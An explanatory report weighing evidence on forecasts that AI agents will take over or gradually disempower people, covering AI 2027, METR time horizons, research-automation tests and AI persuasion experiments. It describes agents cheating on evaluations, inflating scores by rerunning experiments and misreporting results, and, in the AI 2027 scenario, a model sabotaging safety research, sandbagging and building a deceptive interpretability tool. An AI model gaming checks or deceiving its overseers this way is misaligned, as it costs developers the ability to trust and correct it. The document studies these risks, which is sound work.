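# Evidence for and against forecasts that autonomous AI systems will gain influence over people

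## What is forecast, and what must hold for it to come true

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code terminal, email or a payment card. For example, a system that compares flights, fills in the passenger's details and pays for the ticket is an agent, but a chatbot that only lists the flights is not. Some researchers expect agents to acquire broad influence over people and institutions, possibly within years, and fear that people will be unable to take it back. In one kind of forecast, called takeover, AI systems seize control fairly quickly and against people's wishes. In the other, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence by handing work and decisions to AI in many separate steps, without any seizure of power.

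### Agents, autonomy and influence

Autonomy means how long and how well an agent works without a person directing, correcting or rescuing it. It depends on both the software and what users permit. *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional timeline of AI development by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, illustrates the role of permission. Its early agents order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but ask for confirmation before buying anything. Over the next few years, users get into the habit of letting agents make small purchases unchecked.

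Influence is the power to change what people believe, decide or do, or what an institution decides. It can come through persuasion, as when a voter argues with a chatbot about a ballot measure and changes their opinion. It can come through advice, as when a tenant asks an assistant whether a lease looks fair and signs because the assistant found nothing wrong. It can also come through delegated authority, as when a shop owner lets an agent reorder stock and pay the suppliers, and then the agent need not change anyone's mind. A system can have influence without seeking it. A navigation app that sends ten thousand drivers down the same side street influences them, though it is designed only to find the shortest route.

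Influence held by an AI system is different from influence that people exert by using one. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, treats the latter as a danger of its own. In her invented scenario, a company called Apex AI wins three of the nine seats on a government council and supplies the council's AI advisers, which covertly slant their advice towards Apex's interests. Apex's executives hold the power in that case. The two kinds of influence differ in whose goal they serve and who could redirect them, which can be hard to establish from outside. An official who receives slanted advice sees the same slant whether it came from an executive or from a flaw in training. Hadshar also points out that some of the conditions that would let AI systems seize power would also let the people controlling them seize it. Still, a propaganda campaign that people run with a chatbot is mainly evidence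 about the influence of people.

### The takeover forecast

Paul Christiano, the researcher behind a widely used method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, defined takeover in a Toronto lecture reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). Under his definition, AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.

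*AI 2027* sets out step by step how that could happen. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, an imaginary American company called OpenBrain uses its agents for AI research, because faster research yields better agents. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. A year later Agent-2 triples the pace. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed, but progress only quadruples because research requires more than programming. By September 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, make a year's worth of algorithmic progress in a week, and OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the work.

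In the story, the trouble starts in training, where OpenBrain rewards its models for succeeding at hard tasks but can check their honesty only in a narrow range of cases. The training leaves Agent-4 with a drive to succeed and to advance research, and it treats the company's written rules as an annoyance. It does not try to escape from its data centre. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider an escape possible but less likely, because a model that appears obedient gets to design its successor. Agent-4 therefore sabotages safety research so that the next model will serve Agent-4. Monitors notice that copies of Agent-4 perform better on some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to them, as though they were holding back without it. A whistleblower leaks the findings. With a Chinese rival two months behind, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using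 Agent-4.

The scenario splits into two endings here, and in the more hopeful one the developers slow down. In the other, Agent-5 arrives in November 2027 and starts winning people's trust. It builds a fake tool for inspecting its own reasoning, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. By December, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders consult it for hours a day, and it has begun to slant its advice and trade favours among them. Because people could probably still switch it off, it works through existing institutions and avoids an open coup. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that interviewed Kokotajlo, summarises this path as leading to AI takeover by 2030. Up to the end of 2027, though, officials have given Agent-5 most of the power it holds, and it has taken very little by force.

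The title of *AI 2027* has caused a misunderstanding about dates. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when much of the probability is spread over later years. By September 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2029, with an 80–90% chance of AGI within a decade, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed him. If 2027 passes without AGI, that would count against the forecast, but by less than the title suggests. The section on the accuracy of forecasts covers how well the scenario's earlier predictions have held up.

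In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which its authors call "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond people in nearly every field, from 2030 to 2040. The danger is the same as in the first scenario, but this time governments intervene in time to address it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. Because *AI 2040* is a plan, little in it can be scored as a forecast. It does show that its authors believe human choices can change the outcome.

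### The gradual forecast

Gradual disempowerment can happen through ordinary decisions to delegate, without a system like Agent-4. A company gives hiring or pricing decisions to AI because its competitors have done so, a ministry does the same with benefit claims, and each handover looks sensible on its own. Over time, fewer outcomes depend on what any person wants or understands, and people lose the jobs, skills and bargaining power they once used to steer institutions. The idea reached a general audience in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem". The full argument appears with the evidence on organisations that delegate.

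People routinely hand over decisions, and they can undo most of these handovers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where humanity loses both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. People might remain alive and even prosperous. Under this definition, a government that runs on AI advice has not permanently disempowered its citizens as long as they can still vote the arrangement out and have a workable replacement. The definition applies equally to the outcome of a takeover.

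### Who expects what

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He found it hard to say what counts as high. Wells reports that Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he said on a podcast that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and said he was speaking as a private citizen.

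These numbers are only just compatible. A steady 10% a year compounds to 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³). To reach 50% after a first year at 10%, the combined risk over the next two years would have to be about 44%. Christiano did say that much of the risk lies further out, and the 50% estimate is conditional on the fastest possible development, while the 10% estimate is not. One of his reasons was the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Those results are strong evidence of capability, meaning what a system can do when someone asks or pushes it, but much weaker evidence of propensity, meaning what it tends to do unprompted.

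Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, said that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to ensure it stays under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He argued partly by analogy, saying that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. The analogy is a reason to doubt that control will be easy, but it doesn't show when AI systems might gain influence or how quickly, and Hinton gave no probability in the reported remarks.

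Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) also records that he considers the risk from existing models low. His estimate and Christiano's are for different outcomes. AI systems could take over and leave people alive, and people could in principle use AI to cause a catastrophe without any AI system holding power. Averaging the two estimates, or treating one as confirmation of the other, would therefore be a mistake.

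The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly however fast AI research advances. They also distinguished intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system controls only what people connect it to and let it run, and that auditing, monitoring and restricted access can limit that control. AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote, but this does not settle the dispute, which is largely about how readily capable systems gain control over anything outside the laboratory.

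### Four conditions

For either family of forecast to come true, four things must hold:

1. Agents can work for a long time without people.
2. They obtain influence, through persuasion, through people's reliance on their advice, or through delegation.
3. That influence serves ends that people would not endorse.
4. People fail to stop or reverse it.

All four conditions hold in *AI 2027*. Agent-4 runs a research programme that its supervisors cannot follow, the company entrusts it with cybersecurity, it pursues its own goals, and the committee votes to continue. In *AI 2040*, the last condition fails.

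A forecast that requires several conditions to hold is less probable than any one of them. If each of the four conditions had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41%. The 80% is only illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the same risk factors in every case, because different mechanisms reach the same endpoint by different routes. They also insist that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. For example, an agent that works unaided for a week partly meets the condition on autonomy, but this is not evidence about whose ends it would serve.

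The two families differ on those ends. In a takeover, the agents themselves seek power, either because training gave them goals of their own or because power helps with almost any goal. Whether capable agents would behave this way is disputed and needs separate treatment. Institutions can also drift into the same condition without any agent seeking it. Suppose an insurer lets agents settle claims because its rivals do, and the regulator uses agents to review the files. Every agent follows its instructions. Ten years later, the result is one that no customer would have chosen, in which no employee at the insurer or the regulator can judge a disputed claim and the rules have shifted towards whatever the agents process most cheaply.

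The same finding can matter a lot for one family of forecasts and very little for the other. Assessing takeover forecasts requires evidence about whether agents tend to pursue goals nobody gave them, conceal what they do, or resist correction. Tests that find none of this should lower the estimated probability of a takeover, but only modestly if a capable agent could hide such behaviour. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it very plausible that scheming like Agent-4's, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, would go uncaught. Such test results are weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, because perfectly obedient agents could bring it about. Assessing that forecast requires evidence from organisations about how many decisions go through without a person who could judge them, how often people overrule the system, and whether anyone who handed over a decision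 has managed to take it back.

How people can regain control also depends on how they lost it. To stop a takeover, they have to detect it and cut the agents off while they still can. An insurer that has handed its claims department over to AI systems and wants it back has to find people who remember how to settle a claim.

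## How far agents can work without people

Both families of forecast need agents that can work for a long time without human direction or help. The best-known measure of progress towards such agents is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours.

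### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the result of each. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates.

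An agent then attempts every task six times, with tools and with limits on time and on the amount of text it can generate. Software and human reviewers look through the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so METR reads the horizon off the curve where it crosses 50%. With a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, the model would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

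METR warns that its "time horizon" measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The people they are compared with start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an eight-hour horizon does not amount to a day's work by an experienced employee who knows the project. METR found that horizons grew similarly in other fields but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

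### When the test tasks become too easy

The time horizon of leading models has doubled about every four months on METR's plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. By June 2026, METR's lowest estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, which implies a doubling about every four and a half months. That estimate is much less reliable than the one for GPT-5 because the tasks have become too easy.

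To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. If a model completes nearly all of them, the results don't show how much longer a task it could handle. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated", and METR now marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

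Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested the model, it exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the estimate of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

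The choice between these numbers matters for autonomy. An agent that passes a test by finding the answer key has shown some skill, but it hasn't produced work an employer could use. Someone has to check its work for cheating, so it isn't working without people in the sense the forecasts require.

METR has had to use evidence beyond the old plot to assess the newest models. In September, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with easily verified results. METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and one task, training a small language model as fast as possible. It was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Two months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model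 capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

A saturated test therefore can't distinguish a model that handles two-day tasks from one that handles two-month tasks, and it would also miss a slowdown. Other evidence suggests that agents can handle tasks toward the longer end of that range, at least in software work that is easy to verify. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code, and they can complete versions that would take a person weeks. They were significantly weaker at work that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

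### From even odds to reliable work

A 50% success rate is useful for measurement, but few people would hand over a payroll on those terms. A simple model shows how fast the horizon shrinks when the work has to be dependable. Assume that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, however long it has been going. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

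p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

With a 16-hour horizon, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a 32-hour one. The longest task it can complete with reliability p takes t = h × log₂(1/p) hours, where h is its horizon in hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, if the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
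| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute 23 seconds |

By the same formula, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 550 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks, to complete an eight-hour task 99% of the time. That is about five doublings from 16 hours, which would take about 20 months if the horizon kept doubling every four months. The table is therefore a reason to expect delay, but not to expect that agents will stay unreliable. METR found very similar trends for its 50% and 80% horizons and expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow them.

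The constant failure rate is only an approximation. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failure rate were constant, all tasks of that length would have been about equally likely to fail, but the results depended heavily on the task. Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes, so an early mistake need not cause a long task to fail.

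Horizons at high success rates also depend on the shape of the curve. METR's logistic curve with a 16-hour horizon and β equal to 1 would give an 80% horizon of 4 hours, compared with 5 hours above, and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, compared with 14 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

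These details affect how much influence an agent can hold. The shop owner in the previous section has an agent that reorders stock and pays the suppliers. If it places 100 orders a month and gets 80% right, the owner must check all 100 to find the 20 mistakes, and so still makes the decisions. At 99% there is one mistake a month, and checking may cost more than the mistake does. People stop checking at about that point, and the agent then has control in practice as well as on paper. GPT-5's results suggest that this will happen unevenly, because an owner can safely stop checking the kinds of order the agent always gets right long before its average accuracy is high.

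Reliability matters less when results are easy to check. An agent that succeeds half the time and gets ten independent attempts will succeed at least once in 99.9% of cases, and a test program can pick out the attempt that worked. Repeated attempts don't help with tasks that the agent gets wrong every time, and they require a test that the agent can't fool. The ease of checking also partly explains why the record elsewhere is much patchier than the mathematical results that impressed Christiano. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof at once, but nobody has a program that scores a pricing policy or a choice of research topic.

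### Research with no answer key

Everything *AI 2027* forecasts after its first year depends on agents taking over AI research. Much of that work cannot be checked automatically, and three groups have tried to measure how well agents do it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of time on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and no internet access. Its method had to beat a strong baseline, and Epoch compared the gain with that of a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own past mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

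GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% at equal running time, because it slowed training down. That 15% apparently came from copying techniques that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, though the model reported that it had. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and both wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing. Sol's write-up left its reruns out.

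Newer models did better on the task, but the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Knowing the idea was therefore not enough, because carrying it out was also difficult. Epoch has compared agents with only one human invention so far, and another might have suited them better. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models score far higher than models of a year ago would have.

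In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one paper per agent. Each agent had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to run the model, additional computing power for experiments and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, graded one agent's results 2 and the other's 1 on a conference scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

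The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete documents. During the runs, people fixed a bug in the software around the model, granted the extension and asked for a more readable rewrite. Of eleven collaborators who predicted the outcome beforehand, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents instead failed on judgment. One planned to explore for 42 hours but chose a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments that could not have shown whether the ideas worked, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

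The two agents also made poor use of good criticism. In fifteen rounds of review, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither reconsidered the premise. A human researcher under the same deadline might do the same, but a good supervisor would have told them to start again, which is most of what supervising such work involves.

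Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents started with marketable claims and dropped them as contrary evidence accumulated. This difference may be due to the tasks, since Epoch's agents were trying to raise a number while these agents were trying to answer a question, but two small studies of different models aren't enough to tell.

The study is limited because it covers only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had answered the same questions themselves in another way. A repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the failures, so a quirk of the original setup is a less likely explanation. METR found a similar weakness in November tests that included some of the more capable models released since the study. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and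 its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

There is strong evidence on the other side that AI is speeding up research. METR studied this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises its central estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026): capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.) Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

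A team can double its speed with agents that fail at open-ended research. If engineering takes up half of the team's time and agents reduce that half to almost nothing, the team works about twice as fast, though people still choose every question. It can't go faster than that until agents take over some of the choosing. The speed-up matters for takeover forecasts mainly because it brings more capable systems sooner. Today's agents may still need people despite the speed-up, and their failure in research tests doesn't rule out that next year's agents will work without them.

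### What agents do at work

Developers have started to publish figures on their internal use of AI, which are closer to real use than any benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people at the company set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

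More detailed OpenAI figures followed in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models. The OpenAI researchers who used coding agents most ran up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs, so they evidently find the agents worth using at these success rates. The figures do not show how many hours an agent typically runs before somebody steps in, which would measure autonomy more directly.

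Some critics think the company data undermine METR's plot. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate what METR's 80% horizon would be for the models that OpenAI and Google use internally. His estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the most capable models of early September, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours from the benchmarks, while his ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

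The gap is large, but part of it comes from comparing different things. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions, while requests from colleagues are often vague, depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down, and sometimes can't be met at all. Naam addresses this objection himself. His benchmark figures are also extrapolated to task lengths at which METR no longer considers its own suite reliable. Still, work in an organisation is much more like the requests at OpenAI than like METR's tasks, so the lower figures are more relevant to the question of influence.

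OpenAI's numbers also provide a rough check on the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. Under that assumption, a 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours would imply a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours and an 80% horizon of 52 minutes. Naam's ratio implies an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. The dates and the mix of tasks may differ, but if both figures are roughly right, agents at OpenAI fail on short tasks considerably more often than a constant rate predicts, and long tasks that happen to suit them raise their average. In that case, an agent that finished three hours of research unaided might still need supervision on a 20-minute job of another kind.

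Epoch ran a similar test on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. In a smaller, earlier trial by Epoch's Anson Ho, AI had failed every task he tried to hand over. In the new test, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The next month Epoch tested six models, including the new leaders Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee. A report that is two-thirds right can save its author a good deal of time, but the author still has to work on it before it goes out.

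### The AI Village

The AI Village is one of the longest-running public trials of agents outside companies. The organisation AI Digest gives several models a computer each, internet access and a shared chat, and sets them a goal in the outside world. No test program checks their work, and they often have no clear instructions. Success also depends on getting people to do something, so the trial is relevant to influence as well as autonomy.

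In 2025, four AI agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park that June. The agents wrote the story, slides and website, opened a sign-up form and promoted the event on Twitter. They struggled to find a venue. Over 26 days, working two hours a day, three of them sent a total of eight emails to venues. One venue cost $7,500, but the agents had no money, and the budget they were relying on had been made up by OpenAI's o3. It also made up a mailing list of 93 people, which all four agents spent four days looking for while human visitors repeatedly told them it did not exist.

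People helped the agents at many points. A visitor to the chat pointed out that a library could be booked online, and another person reported that the sign-up form was broken. On day 20 the organisers told the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park, and they also provided someone to film the event. A volunteer who had answered an agent's tweet read out the slides. The event probably would not have happened without these people. However, the agents found the volunteer and most of the audience themselves, which is a modest form of influence. All four models are now well over a year old, and agents loop and idle less often than they did in 2025. Current agents are more likely to need similar help than to make the same mistakes.

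The village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025. In the 2026 fundraiser, far more capable models raised $510. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) gives two main reasons. First, in 2025 people could join the agents' chat to encourage and help them, and most donations came from people following along. By 2026 the organisers had closed the chat to everyone but the agents. Second, the idea had lost its novelty, since many people now use agents at work.

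The closed chat is the more convincing explanation, because it removed helpers and likely donors at the same time. If most of the $2,000 raised in 2025 came from spectators who enjoyed the show, the total reflected the size and goodwill of the audience the organisers had gathered, and only partly the agents' skill at raising money. Lost novelty is also plausible, but it is hard to test because the first AI fundraiser can't be repeated. Running the same models with the chat open and then closed would at least separate the effect of the helpers. With one fundraiser a year and sums this small, a few generous donors could account for the whole difference.

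Neither reason explains how the agents chose to spend their time. They had the skills to produce several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 had attracted hundreds the year before. The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI systems. They had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the village and continued to do so. On one blogging platform for agents, with 37 writers, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

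## Persuading people in conversation

The agents in the AI Village struggled to find an audience. Persuasion researchers pay people to take part in their experiments, so the results show how persuasive an AI system can be once it has an audience. In text conversations, AI now shifts people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. It is much less certain how far that advantage extends to elections, purchases or official decisions.

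### How a persuasion experiment works

A participant first rates their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed change in the law, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to talk with either a partner who argues for the statement or, in the control group, a chatbot that discusses something neutral. Afterwards the participant rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if the group that heard the argument ends up with higher ratings than the control group, the argument very probably caused the difference. The control group is needed because people's ratings can change between the first and second time they are asked, even when nobody argues for the statement.

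Researchers report the effects in percentage points, which mean different things for different outcomes. Suppose the control group ends with an average rating of 45 and the treatment group with 58. The effect is 13 points, but it could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides. For a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition, a 13-point effect means 13 more signatures per hundred people.

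Later research builds on two large projects from 2025. In *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models and found that filling a conversation with facts increased persuasion more than tailoring it to the person or using a larger model. In *Nature*, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots could shift voters' preferences in the United States, Canada and Poland, again largely through facts and evidence. Neither project settled how AI compares with skilled human persuaders.

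### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and expert humans persuade people, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

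The human persuaders included random online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations.

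| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's effect was about 13 points. Its lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over random laypeople. Good and bad persuaders may therefore differ less than one would expect, at least when strangers type to each other about policy. The highest estimate for any individual person was 9.9 points, well below AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

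The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions in which 43 of the debaters used a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could read the AI's instructions, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The 4.1-point gap that remained after coaching comes from a comparison within the second experiment. Calculated the same way, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points, not 4.6.

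In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The set-up put the human persuaders at a disadvantage in some ways. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, and canvassers work mostly by talking. The limits on pasting and typing kept AI-written text out of the human side, but an experienced fundraiser with a file of good answers would probably have done somewhat better.

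### The volume of information

The AI normally replied with 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait 92 seconds before each reply and shortened its messages to about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

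Their explanation is that speed lets the AI fit more claims into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have helped as well. Participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the participant felt the partner had made things up.

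The experiment shows that the AI needs its high output to win, but it is less clear why the output works, because the restriction changed length and speed together and so didn't isolate the effect of the claims. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that facts are the whole explanation. In two experiments with 19,145 people, telling chatbots to use information in their arguments made them no more persuasive overall than simply telling them to persuade. The instruction helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. When GPT-5 chose its own approach, it often urged people to do something, such as call their state representative, and opinions shifted more in conversations with such appeals.

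The two findings are compatible if the amount of argument matters more than the kind. Chen and colleagues' chatbots could all write at length, and in their second experiment the median conversation contained 757 words from the chatbot and 68 from the participant. The researchers didn't slow the chatbots down, so their study doesn't contradict the result with the restricted AI.

### Opinions and actions

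In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether AI can also get people to act, which takes more effort than changing a rating. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects ranging from nuclear disarmament to pig welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Donations, which only the first experiment took from participants' own bonuses, rose by a modest 8 pence on average.

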